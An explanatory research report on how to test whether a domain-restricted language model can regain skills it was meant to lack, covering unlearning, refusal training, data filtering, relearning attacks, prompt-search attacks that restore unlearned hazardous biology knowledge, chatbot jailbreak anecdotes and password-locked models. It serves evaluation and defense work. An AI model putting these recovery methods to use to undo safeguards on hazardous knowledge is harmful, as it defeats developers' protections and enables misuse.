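# Testing whether a domain-restricted language model can recover skills outside its domain

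## What is a domain-restricted language model, and why test it?

A domain-restricted language model is one that its developer has trained or modified to perform in one domain and to lack or withhold skills outside it. Companies restrict models to keep customer-service software on topic. Researchers and AI developers also restrict them to keep hazardous knowledge, such as parts of virology, out of models that are useful for other things. In both cases, the developer claims that the model cannot or will not do certain things. One way to check this claim is to try to undo the restriction, by prompting or further training, and record how much effort that takes.

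Shopping assistants are an everyday example of domain-restricted language models. In late 2023 Chris White, a software engineer in California, opened the chat window on a Chevrolet dealer's website, saw that it was powered by ChatGPT, and asked for a Python script. The chatbot wrote one, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). The company that supplied the chatbot replied that visitors had spent hours trying to make it misbehave and had mostly failed. Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that the chatbot often kept the conversation on cars. It therefore refused some off-topic requests but granted others. It could write Python because it ran on a general-purpose model that had been given a sales role.

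Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, is built similarly. Amazon lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet among the models behind it. For Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, published in March 2026, a reporter got Rufus to compare two processor architectures on the first attempt, but Rufus refused most later requests. It is debatable whether the comparison was a lapse, since people do shop for processors.

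Some of these stories are false. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* looked into viral posts in which restaurant chatbots appeared to write code. A Chipotle spokeswoman had said that the post about its bot was photoshopped and that the bot neither uses generative AI nor can write code. A customer who asks that bot for a script will get nothing useful. A well-guarded Rufus may also give the customer nothing, but unlike Chipotle's bot, it has an underlying model that could have written the script.

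Deployers have ordinary reasons to care about the difference. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) gives the example of a health service that offers the public a chatbot for simple medical questions. Outsiders could use it as a general assistant at the health service's expense, or coax it into replies that embarrass the service. The law may also require the deployer to validate the system, which is very hard for a model that will discuss anything. With hazardous biology, the worry is misuse, and a refusal that gives way under mild pressure does little to prevent it.

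In this report, the restricted model is the model under test, and an out-of-domain task is a task that the developer wants the model to be unable or unwilling to do. The target domain (called the "forget" domain in many papers) is the subject whose skills the developer has removed or withheld. The retained domain covers the subjects in which the model should stay competent.

### How a language model acquires a skill

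A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

L(y|x) = l(y₁|x) · l(y₂|x, y₁) · l(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to lower the next-token loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3 (in natural logarithms), and one that gives 0.05 has a loss of about 3.0. Loss on text from one subject is therefore a rough measure of skill in that subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) use loss on medical articles this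 way in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, which starts from random weights and uses an enormous body of general text. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) were small by commercial standards, yet they were trained on 550 billion tokens. At this stage, a model learns skills from the text without anyone selecting them individually. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller, more selective dataset, such as a few thousand questions with good answers.

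Developers often fine-tune a model with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. They freeze the original weights and add to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, BA, training only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) used adapters of rank 16, which for a matrix of that size hold about 131,000 numbers, under one percent as many. Because adapters take few computing resources to train, developers use them to impose restrictions and testers use them to undo restrictions.

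Prompting with examples doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts a few solved problems before a new one, and the model continues the pattern. For example, the prompt might contain three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence without one.

### Four ways to restrict a model

In the simplest restriction, the deployer writes a system prompt instructing the model to answer only requests about its subject and decline the rest. The software places this text before every user's message, and the model's weights stay unchanged. Refusal training instead trains the model to follow the same rule by changing its weights. Yunis and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model on accepted requests paired with real answers and rejected requests paired with the sentence "I cannot answer that." A variant, direct preference optimization, shows the model both replies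 to each request and trains it to favour the real answer for accepted requests and the refusal for rejected ones. The training makes the model more likely to refuse a question about Python, but no term in the training objective requires the weights supporting Python to change.

Deployers can also add a second program that checks the model's output. Emde and colleagues pair a general model L with a small guide model G that was trained only on in-domain text. L generates an answer y of N tokens, and the system releases it only if log₂[L(y|x)/G(y)] is at most kN, where k is a threshold that the deployer sets. After T rejected answers, the system abstains. Because G does not take the prompt as input, the probability that the system outputs y is at most 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for any prompt. Few restrictions come with such a proof, but it covers only the combined system, and someone who can run L without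 G has an unrestricted model.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model to corrupt its internal representations of target-domain text. Another, circuit breaking, trains adapters at several layers to keep the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) unchanged on retained text and to turn them at right angles to their original direction on target-domain text. These methods change the weights, but the developer can't be sure they changed whatever stores the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper by quoting Jain and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning usually learns a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain intact. Unlearning also overlaps with refusal training. Yunis and colleagues use circuit breaking to make a model refuse off-topic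 requests, while O'Brien and colleagues use it to suppress knowledge of biology.

Deleting a skill would be easier if the developer knew where in the network it sat. Confinement methods arrange this in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They add new neurons to chosen layers, train the model from scratch while steering the learning from selected target-domain tokens into those neurons, and then delete them, with a very short fine-tuning on retained text to repair the damage. The related method in Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, divides the weights beforehand into a "forget" part and a "retain" part and treats each text according to its label:

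- On target-domain text, the trainer computes the updates for all weights as usual and then sets those for the retain part to zero, so that only the forget part learns.
- On text known to be harmless, the trainer switches the forget part off while the model reads, and the retain part learns to manage without it.
- On text of uncertain label, all weights learn normally.

After training, the developer sets all the weights in the forget part to zero. To remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for the forget part. The design is weakest on the uncertain texts, because what the model learns from them can be stored in weights that aren't deleted. Both groups report that much of it ends up in the forget part anyway.

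Data filtering acts earliest, by keeping target-domain text away from the model during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues check every document against a list of keywords, and a small classifier decides whether to keep those with two or more hits. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, since a harmless document can contain a few sentences of medicine. They either blank those tokens out or let the model read them without training it to predict them. The second option keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still form some useful representation of what it reads. A developer can also start from a narrow collection instead of trimming a broad one. For one of their guide models, Emde and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on Shakespeare alone. In all these designs, the weights are never updated on the excluded text, apart from what the filter missed.

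### Withheld, partly removed, never learned

An out-of-domain skill can be in one of three states in the finished model. A withheld skill is fully present in the weights, but the model does not display it. For example, a car dealer's chatbot might write Python in one conversation and discuss only cars in the next. A partly removed skill has lost some of what it needs. After unlearning, a model might still identify a Python loop and explain its purpose, yet write programs that do not run. A never-learned skill has no basis in the weights beyond what the model learned from other material, as with a model trained only on novels and never on code.

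Cloud and colleagues define a robustly unlearned model as one that lacks the internal mechanisms or knowledge a task requires, rather than one that merely performs poorly on the task. The distinction matters because an observer sees poor performance in all three states.

The method used to restrict a model suggests whether a skill is absent or only withheld, but does not settle the question. Unlearning is meant to remove a skill, but may only cause the model to withhold it. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning the skill at all, but an imperfect filter can still let it learn a good deal. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained stray French phrases, which were enough for users to get basic French from the model with a suitable prompt. A generally competent model can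 also often use a fact it never saw in training if the relevant page is in the prompt, so lacking a fact does not mean the model cannot do the task.

These differences determine what an attempt to undo the restriction involves. If the skill is withheld, the tester uses elicitation to bring out a skill that the weights already support. If the skill was removed or never taught, the model has to acquire it through new training, which this report calls relearning in both cases. A partly removed skill may require both elicitation and relearning.

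### Who can push back

How much a restriction is worth depends on who is trying to get around it, and with what access.

A member of the public using a chat window can only write prompts and read the replies. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, can screen both prompts and replies, and can withdraw the product, as the dealer's supplier did within days. Even a system prompt is an obstacle for this user, though perhaps a small one.

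A customer of a fine-tuning service can do more than write prompts. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and hosts the result. The provider keeps the weights and can inspect the uploaded data and limit its amount, but the customer's examples still change the weights. The model's habit of refusing therefore has to withstand training as well as clever wording.

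Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can, without supervision, leave out the system prompt, remove the surrounding filters, fine-tune for as long as their hardware and data allow, or connect the model to a search engine that supplies missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues call arbitrary modification by downstream users the defining challenge for the safety of open models. The developer cannot correct a mistake after release because no one can recall the copies. A restriction that suits a hosted shopping assistant may therefore be nearly useless once the weights are public, and a claim that a model "cannot" do something is incomplete unless it specifies what access the user has.

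### Why a benchmark score does not settle which state a skill is in

A low mark on a standard exam in the target domain doesn't show which of the three states the model is in, even though the exam is the obvious check and a low mark is the result the developer hopes for.

Refusals cause part of the confusion because an automatic marker that compares each reply with a reference answer gives no credit to either "I cannot answer that" or a wrong answer. Yunis and colleagues avoid this by measuring separately whether the model answered and how good the answer was. But when the model answers badly, it is still impossible to tell from the reply whether it lacked the knowledge or training had taught it to misapply what it knew.

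A model can't refuse to answer a multiple-choice question if the tester simply compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. With four options, guessing scores 25 percent on average. A model that scores at that level may lack the knowledge, or its knowledge may no longer reach the part of the computation that picks a letter. A model with no knowledge of the subject can also score above chance if the wording of the options gives away some answers. O'Brien and colleagues prepared a separate subset of their biology questions to limit such shortcuts.

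A restriction can inflate next-token loss without removing the underlying skill, even though this measure seems more direct because it involves neither refusals nor answer letters. Suppose a method pushes the probability of a few hundred Spanish words close to zero and does nothing else. Loss on Spanish text will rise sharply, but the model will keep its Spanish grammar and vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues guard against this in their Spanish experiments by fitting a simple correction to the output probabilities before they measure the loss. Rathi and Radford see a related bias in their own work. Their filter acts directly on the quantity that the loss measures, which makes the filter look more effective than it is, so they also test their largest models with multiple-choice and free-response questions.

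A low score may also have nothing to do with the target domain. Aggressive unlearning can damage a model's general abilities, so that it fails at Python along with most other tasks.

Even a flawless exam measures only what a model can do when it is tested, so it can't show how much training the model would need to recover a skill. Two models might both score 25 percent on a four-option programming test, yet one might return to full marks after training on a handful of solved problems, while the other might need as much text as a model that had never seen code.

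## How can a test tell a hidden skill from a newly learned one?

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a restricted model on 500 solved Python exercises, and its score on new exercises rises from 2 percent to 60 percent. The training may have stopped the model from suppressing a skill it already had, or it may have taught the model Python. Both could produce the same score from the same examples, so the higher score alone does not show that the model had the skill before training.

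*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual ways of scoring a fine-tuning run do not cleanly separate a hidden skill from a newly learned one. In both cases, accuracy and loss can start at the same values and improve with more data. The type of training doesn't distinguish them either. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour that it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning, which trains by reward instead of by example, may only amplify what the model could already do. The tester has to infer whether the skill was already in the weights from how the model responds to training, which usually requires other models for comparison.

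### Three measures and the models they need

The simplest measure compares the restricted model with its unrestricted twin, a model of the same architecture and training compute without the restriction:

gap recovered = (score after − score before) / (twin's score − score before)

A value of 0 means that the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means that the restricted model matched its twin. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an example from Łucki and colleagues. A model scored 64.4 percent on questions about hazardous biology before unlearning with RMU and 29.9 percent afterward. Fine-tuning on five samples from the retained domain raised the score to 62.4 percent. If the original model serves as the twin, the fraction of the gap recovered is 32.5/34.5, or 94 percent. This fraction measures how much of the skill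 returned, but not whether it was hidden or newly learned.

A second measure is a cost:

tokens to parity = the smallest amount of target-domain fine-tuning text with which the restricted model reaches its twin's score or loss

Whether ten million tokens is a lot of training to recover a skill depends on how many tokens a model that never had the skill would need to learn it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) criticize earlier relearning tests for counting the training steps or samples that brought the knowledge back without a reliable baseline for deciding whether the count was small.

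A never-taught reference, a comparable model that never saw the target domain, supplies that baseline:

examples-needed ratio = examples the never-taught reference needs / examples the restricted model needs

Both models must reach the same score on the same test. If the reference model needs 20,000 Python exercises and the restricted model needs 100, the ratio is 200, and the restricted model must have kept much of what Python requires. A ratio near 1 means the restricted model learns about as slowly as the reference model, so there is no evidence of a head start. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the restricted model has trouble learning in general, perhaps because the restriction damaged it or because the developer made it resistant to fine-tuning.

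Testers often lack a reference model that was never taught the skill, because someone has to pretrain one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls comparison with a model retrained without the removed data the gold standard of classical machine unlearning, but says it is computationally infeasible for modern language models. Researchers can make this comparison with smaller models. *UNO* (2025), which studies image generators, fine-tuned an unlearned model on 20 samples of the forgotten data for 50 steps and compared the change in its output with that of a model trained only on the retained data.

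One reference may not be enough, since two training runs that differ only in their random seed give slightly different models. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies small models that store facts as links between entities, trained the reference with three seeds. The leakage it measured for its own unlearning method was at least five times the largest spread among the references, so random variation between retraining runs is unlikely to explain it.

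### Training on some removed facts and testing on others

When the target domain consists of separate facts, Deeb and Roger avoided the need for a never-taught reference by designing the test so that the fine-tuning could not teach the answers.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the weights afterwards would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U the unlearning method, and I the mutual information, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a network with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

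1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another. The year Juan Carlos became King of Spain (1975) is no help in dating the release of Pac-Man (1980).
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into a training set T and a test set V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, with the correct answers.
5. Test the model on V.

If fine-tuning on T raises accuracy on V, the answers to V must already have been in the weights, because T does not contain them. The unlearning method suppressed T and V together, so training that reverses the suppression for T tends to reverse it for V as well. If accuracy on V stays near chance, the information is probably gone.

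Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. For each test they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157, and they repeated this with a second split. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-option questions, since unlearning is supposed to remove a fact in any format. There were four datasets:

- Years holds major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
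- MMLU is a general exam. Deeb and Roger sorted its subjects into ten categories with little in common, using four for T, one for V and five as the retained domain.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 questions on biology and cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger cut it down from 3,260 by dropping near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, which the model had to learn by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them.

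They tested RMU and two simpler methods. One of these, gradient difference, raises the model's loss on the removed facts while lowering it on retained text. The other trains the model on random wrong answers. In the main comparison, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained domain fell by at most 5 percent of its original value.

On the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered to at least 88 percent of the accuracy the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Retraining still restored high accuracy on Years even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on the retained domain fell to 25 percent.

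The results differed on Random Birthdays, where RMU again failed to remove most of the information but recovery was below 35 percent for the other two methods. In a correction to his post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that an earlier version of the dataset gave the opposite result because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. He concludes that facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they have only one dataset of facts added this way.

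Deeb and Roger calculate the recovery rate by dividing the retrained model's accuracy by the original model's, without subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model scores 70 percent on four-option questions and the retrained one scores 61.6 percent, the recovery rate is 88 percent, but only 81 percent of the accuracy above the 25 percent chance level has returned. The conclusion about pretrained facts still holds after this correction. The correction matters more for Random Birthdays, because a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of at least 25 percent, so "under 35 percent" may mean that almost nothing was left.

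Researchers now routinely use this attack to check new unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to Years and WMDP-Deduped with the same 80/20 split. Both that paper and *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) report recovery as accuracy after retraining minus accuracy after unlearning. This measure can make a method that barely works look better than it is. If unlearning lowers accuracy from 70 percent to 65 and retraining restores it to 70, the difference is only 5 points, even though retraining recovered all the lost accuracy.

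An attack of this kind also has to recover knowledge that is known to be present. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 percent accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the stored facts stayed in place. The retained set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to learn to hide particular people's birthdays rather than the whole subject. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent, and training on T brought it back to 83 percent. Password-locked models provide the same check for skills, as in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025).

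The attack could still miss facts that remain in the model. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not help the model recall V. In the discussion under his post, Roger imagines a model that recalls the hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password and that withstands all other fine-tuning. The test would not find the facts, though they would still be in the weights. He thinks such resistance is hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources. He and Deeb recovered the facts from a model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to prevent harmful fine-tuning, after trying many learning rates and training lengths. A tester who tried only one setting might have concluded that the information was gone.

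Feng and colleagues question whether the facts in such tests are independent. They produced ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about people who were not in the training set. Phi-1.5 had no hidden knowledge of these people, so it must have learned regularities in the questions or in the invented lives.

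The safeguard is to train and test a model that never learned the material on the same split. Deeb and Roger did this for Random Birthdays. A Llama model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent on V after training on T, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Years has no such control, because there is no Llama 3 trained without twentieth-century history. Educated guessing could explain some of the accuracy recovered on Years, but probably not most of it. In the example Deeb and Roger print, the four possible years for Juan Carlos's accession run from 1971 to 1978, so general knowledge of the period would help little in choosing among them.

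### Why a skill needs a different comparison

A model has to store a thousand random birthdays one by one, but it can do a thousand additions with one procedure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this contrast to divide a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedural skills and language. It argues that better training can shrink the space needed for skills and language, but not the space needed for facts, which is set by their information content. The division is a modelling assumption that no one has measured in a network, but it helps explain why Deeb and Roger's design doesn't work for skills.

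Suppose a tester trains a restricted model to decode a cipher that moves every letter three places along the alphabet, using 300 encoded words with their solutions, and then tests it on 300 different words. A model that has never seen the cipher may work out the rule from the training words and decode all the test words. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model had the skill before this training.

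Deeb and Roger accept this limit and give coding as an example of a capability their evaluation does not cover. They also dropped WMDP questions about the output of a piece of code for this reason.

Roger nevertheless expects that developers could remove many skills in the same way as facts, since writing Python depends on knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions depends on knowing certain patterns. One commenter on his post replies that networks seem to store arbitrary facts and skills in different kinds of circuits, so unlearning may work differently for each. Even if Roger is right, it would still be hard to tell a hidden skill from a newly learned one, because a few hundred Python programs would show the model most of the syntax it needs to write a few hundred others.

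For a skill, then, the tester needs the reference model that was never taught it. The tester trains both models on the same examples and searches equally hard for good training settings for each. Imagine that after 100 exercises the restricted model solves 55 percent of new problems and the reference solves 6 percent. The reference's score is an estimate of what 100 exercises can teach, so the tester would attribute the other 49 points to what the restricted model already had. After 50,000 exercises both models might solve 60 percent, so the tester needs to compare them early in training, before the difference disappears.

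Answer format can also mislead testers early in training. Donoway and colleagues note that a model often learns quickly how to lay out an answer, and that this early gain can look like progress in the skill. They advise scoring only the part that contains the answer. Feng and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with running text and found that models tended to relearn from fewer samples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who tries only one format may therefore overestimate how many examples recovery takes.

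### How much new knowledge can a few examples carry?

A test that lacks a never-taught reference model can partly make up for it by comparing the model's improvement with the amount of information in the training data. Training cannot put more information about a subject into the weights than the data contain. If a model improves by more than the data could have taught it, the rest of the improvement must come from information already in the weights.

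Ten answers to four-option questions carry at most 20 bits of information. That is enough to select one of about a million behaviours a model already has, but far too little to specify the rules of Python.

Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob each answer in a code based on the model's current probabilities, and then both train their copies on it. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit to send, and an answer with a probability of one sixteenth costs four. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost minus what the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

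EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final model's average loss on new examples)

If five answers take 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits to encode during training, and each new answer still takes 1 bit with the final model, then the EDL is 9 − 5 = 4 bits. Memorising answers does not add to the EDL, since it doesn't help with new questions. When the labels are random, the EDL is close to zero however long the training lasts.

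Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to change differently with dataset size depending on whether training elicits a skill or teaches it. When training elicits a skill, the model gains most from the first examples, and EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. When training teaches a skill, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model may need to learn several concepts before any of them help. In a task with 50 equally common concepts, it takes about 225 randomly drawn examples on average to see every concept at least once.

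They also say that a single yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit about which rule applies, which is true if the model gave that label a very low probability. But the average over the possible labels can't exceed one bit, so a tester shouldn't assume that a handful of well-chosen answers gets around the limit.

Testers can also restrict the number of parameters that training may change. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned version of it. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95 percent of the gap. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

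A hundred parameters cannot hold much. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates that a language model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At the higher figure, 100 parameters hold 360 bits, or 45 bytes. Both estimates come from training whole models, so they are only a guide to what a few fine-tuned weights can hold. But even the hard limit for 100 parameters of 32 bits each is 400 bytes, which is too little for a new skill of any complexity.

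The argument gets weaker as the number of parameters grows. Ten thousand parameters could hold 36,000 bits, enough for the answers to 18,000 four-option questions. The 2025 paper also studied ordinary models rather than restricted ones, and its abstract calls the method only "a potential route to distinguish elicitation from teaching". The follow-up, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, across several model families and tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning.

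Counting examples instead of bits can understate how much information the training data contains. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. But a worked solution can be long, and each holds far more than two bits. Training an adapter of rank 1, with 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters, also produced substantial gains. If that percentage is of all 32 billion weights, the adapter still has about 10 million parameters, which could store a great deal. The better evidence for elicitation is that models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse when trained on the same examples, even though their validation loss improved. If the solutions had contained the whole skill, the smaller models should have gained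 something too. However, smaller models may be worse learners, so the comparison supports elicitation but doesn't prove it.

Prompts can also carry information. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that uses a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that brings back unlearned knowledge. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can encode about 1,500 bits. The attack reached nearly 55 percent accuracy on fewer than 1,300 four-option questions. Feng and colleagues count this as about 1,430 bits of answers, so the string could in principle have contained the answers itself.

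To show that a prompt can supply test answers, Feng and colleagues made a small Llama model memorise the test, used it to search for a string, and gave that string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. This is a reason for caution, though part of the rise may come from better use of what the model already knew. The bit count is weaker evidence. It compares the size of the string with the size of the answers without showing that the string held them, and it includes answers that the model could have guessed. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers inject as little information as possible, whether by prompt or by training. By this standard, the five retained-domain samples that restored an RMU model's biology score are better evidence of a hidden skill than extensive biology training would have been.

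### Related knowledge can make a novice learn fast

Even a sound bit count can show only that the examples didn't supply everything the model needed, not that the model already had the skill. Someone who speaks Spanish and Italian can pick up Portuguese quickly without ever having known it, and a language model may also learn a new skill quickly by drawing on related ones.

Donoway and colleagues tested how much related knowledge matters by first teaching models a related skill, in their example multiplication through operator notation. The models then needed about 10 to 100 times less information for the target task, and their EDL changed from the pattern seen in teaching to the pattern seen in elicitation. This is good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge. A low EDL on Python could therefore mean either that the attempt to remove Python failed or that the model knows another programming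 language well.

A head start is also a matter of degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned to match medical terms with their identifiers in a standard catalogue, the Human Phenotype Ontology. The model learned a pair sooner if it already weakly associated the two. A right-or-wrong test before fine-tuning would have missed many of these associations.

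The never-taught reference therefore has to share the restricted model's other knowledge. If the restricted model knows JavaScript and the reference has never seen any code, the examples-needed ratio for Python will be large even if the developer removed every trace of Python. A developer testing whether an unlearning method works needs a reference that also knows JavaScript, so that a large ratio points to leftover Python. Someone worried about misuse may care less about this distinction, because a skill that anyone can restore with 50 examples is a problem whether leftover Python or JavaScript made it easy to restore.

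### When the restricted model never saw the subject

If data filtering worked, the restricted model is itself a never-taught model, so it has no hidden skill to find and its examples-needed ratio is about 1. The test instead measures how much training it takes to teach the skill. Gap recovered shows how much of the twin's ability the model gains from a given amount of training, and tokens to parity shows how much training it needs to match the twin. Full recovery no longer means that the restriction was fake, since the developer never claimed that the model couldn't learn the skill.

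Deeb and Roger's split is still useful as a check on the filter. After training on some of the excluded facts, a filtered model should stay near chance on the others. If it does better, the filter may have missed some documents, or the model may be able to infer the facts from the text the filter kept. Roger raises the second possibility in his post. He doubts that filters will easily remove enough information to stop a large model from guessing, and warns that experiments on smaller models will be an imperfect guide to whether it can.

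The amount of training text needed to teach a missing skill also depends on what the model learned from the retained domain. A filtered model that has read a lot of chemistry and general biology will probably need less virology text than one trained only on novels. The same number of tokens is also easier to collect for some subjects than for others. Anyone can download millions of tokens of Python in an afternoon, but that much text about a rare laboratory technique may not exist.

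## Which out-of-domain tasks make the test informative?

Gap recovered, tokens to parity and the examples-needed ratio are all calculated from task scores, so a badly chosen task makes them meaningless. Suppose a restricted model fails to translate Python into an obscure programming language. If its unrestricted twin also fails, there is no gap to recover, and the restricted model's failure is not evidence that the restriction works.

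### The twin must succeed where the restricted model fails

Rathi and Radford ran into this problem when they trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with and without medical text. Their smaller unfiltered models did so badly on multiple-choice medical questions that comparing them with the filtered models could not show the effect of filtering. They therefore used these questions only for the 1.8-billion-parameter models. Even at that size, models trained on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages, did poorly on the medical benchmarks, so they switched to its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu.

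A twin may also fail because it hasn't learned the question format. Rathi and Radford's models correctly answered 23 percent of a held-out set of multiple-choice questions before they were trained on question formats, and 66 percent after training on 122,000 practice examples.

Format can also bias the comparison against the restricted model if the filter removed exam-style pages along with the target domain. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that their biology keyword filter caught. On biology questions, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6 to 45.6 percent and the filtered model's from 33.9 to 35.8. The gap barely changed, so unfamiliarity with the format probably doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

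The restricted model should start near the score expected from guessing. The gap-recovered measure divides by the difference in score between the restricted model and its twin, so a small difference makes the result noisy. On those biology questions the difference was just under ten points. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, more than a sixth of that difference. Comparing the two models question by question can reduce this error, but a small recovery would still be hard to distinguish from luck. Rathi and Radford's medical exams give a lower starting point. Their filtered models scored near chance on both MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, which has clinical questions in the style of the American licensing exam.

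A high starting score can also mean that the task isn't really outside the domain. For this reason, the processor comparison that Rufus agreed to make would be a poor test.

### Questions that a model can answer without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 four-option questions that test a proxy for more hazardous knowledge. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. Three language models that they gave the answer options without the questions scored 55, 51 and 50 percent. One of these, Llama 3.3, reportedly has a knowledge cutoff before the benchmark's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

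These results change how to interpret an ordinary score. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53 percent when given the questions, only seven points better than the longest-answer rule.

They therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43 percent on the remaining 868, which is better evidence that it had learned some biology. One of the filtered models scored 57 percent on the removed questions and 34 percent on the rest. A tester who used only the removed questions would have concluded that the filter had largely failed.

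This selection probably also discards some fair questions. One removed question is about what a certain enzyme does in influenza viruses. A model with real knowledge of the virus could use that knowledge to pick the true description from the options without seeing the question.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cloze format, in which the prompt contains only the question, so the model can't compare options. The tester computes the probability of each candidate answer separately, corrects for its length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The researchers left out 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. On the other 1,076, the filtered models scored at chance. Comparing options may explain part of their above-chance score on the four-option questions. But the cloze format is also harder, so it could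 hide weak knowledge.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use such hints. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add false information to biology documents, then trained filtered models on them, hoping to make it harder for the models to relearn the biology. Instead, the models' scores on the biology questions often rose. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, and they suspect that the models had become familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. In a relearning test, a tester could mistake this kind of gain for a recovered skill. An easy check is to give the model the options without the questions again after fine-tuning. If its score on the options alone has risen as much as its score on the full questions, the training taught it little biology.

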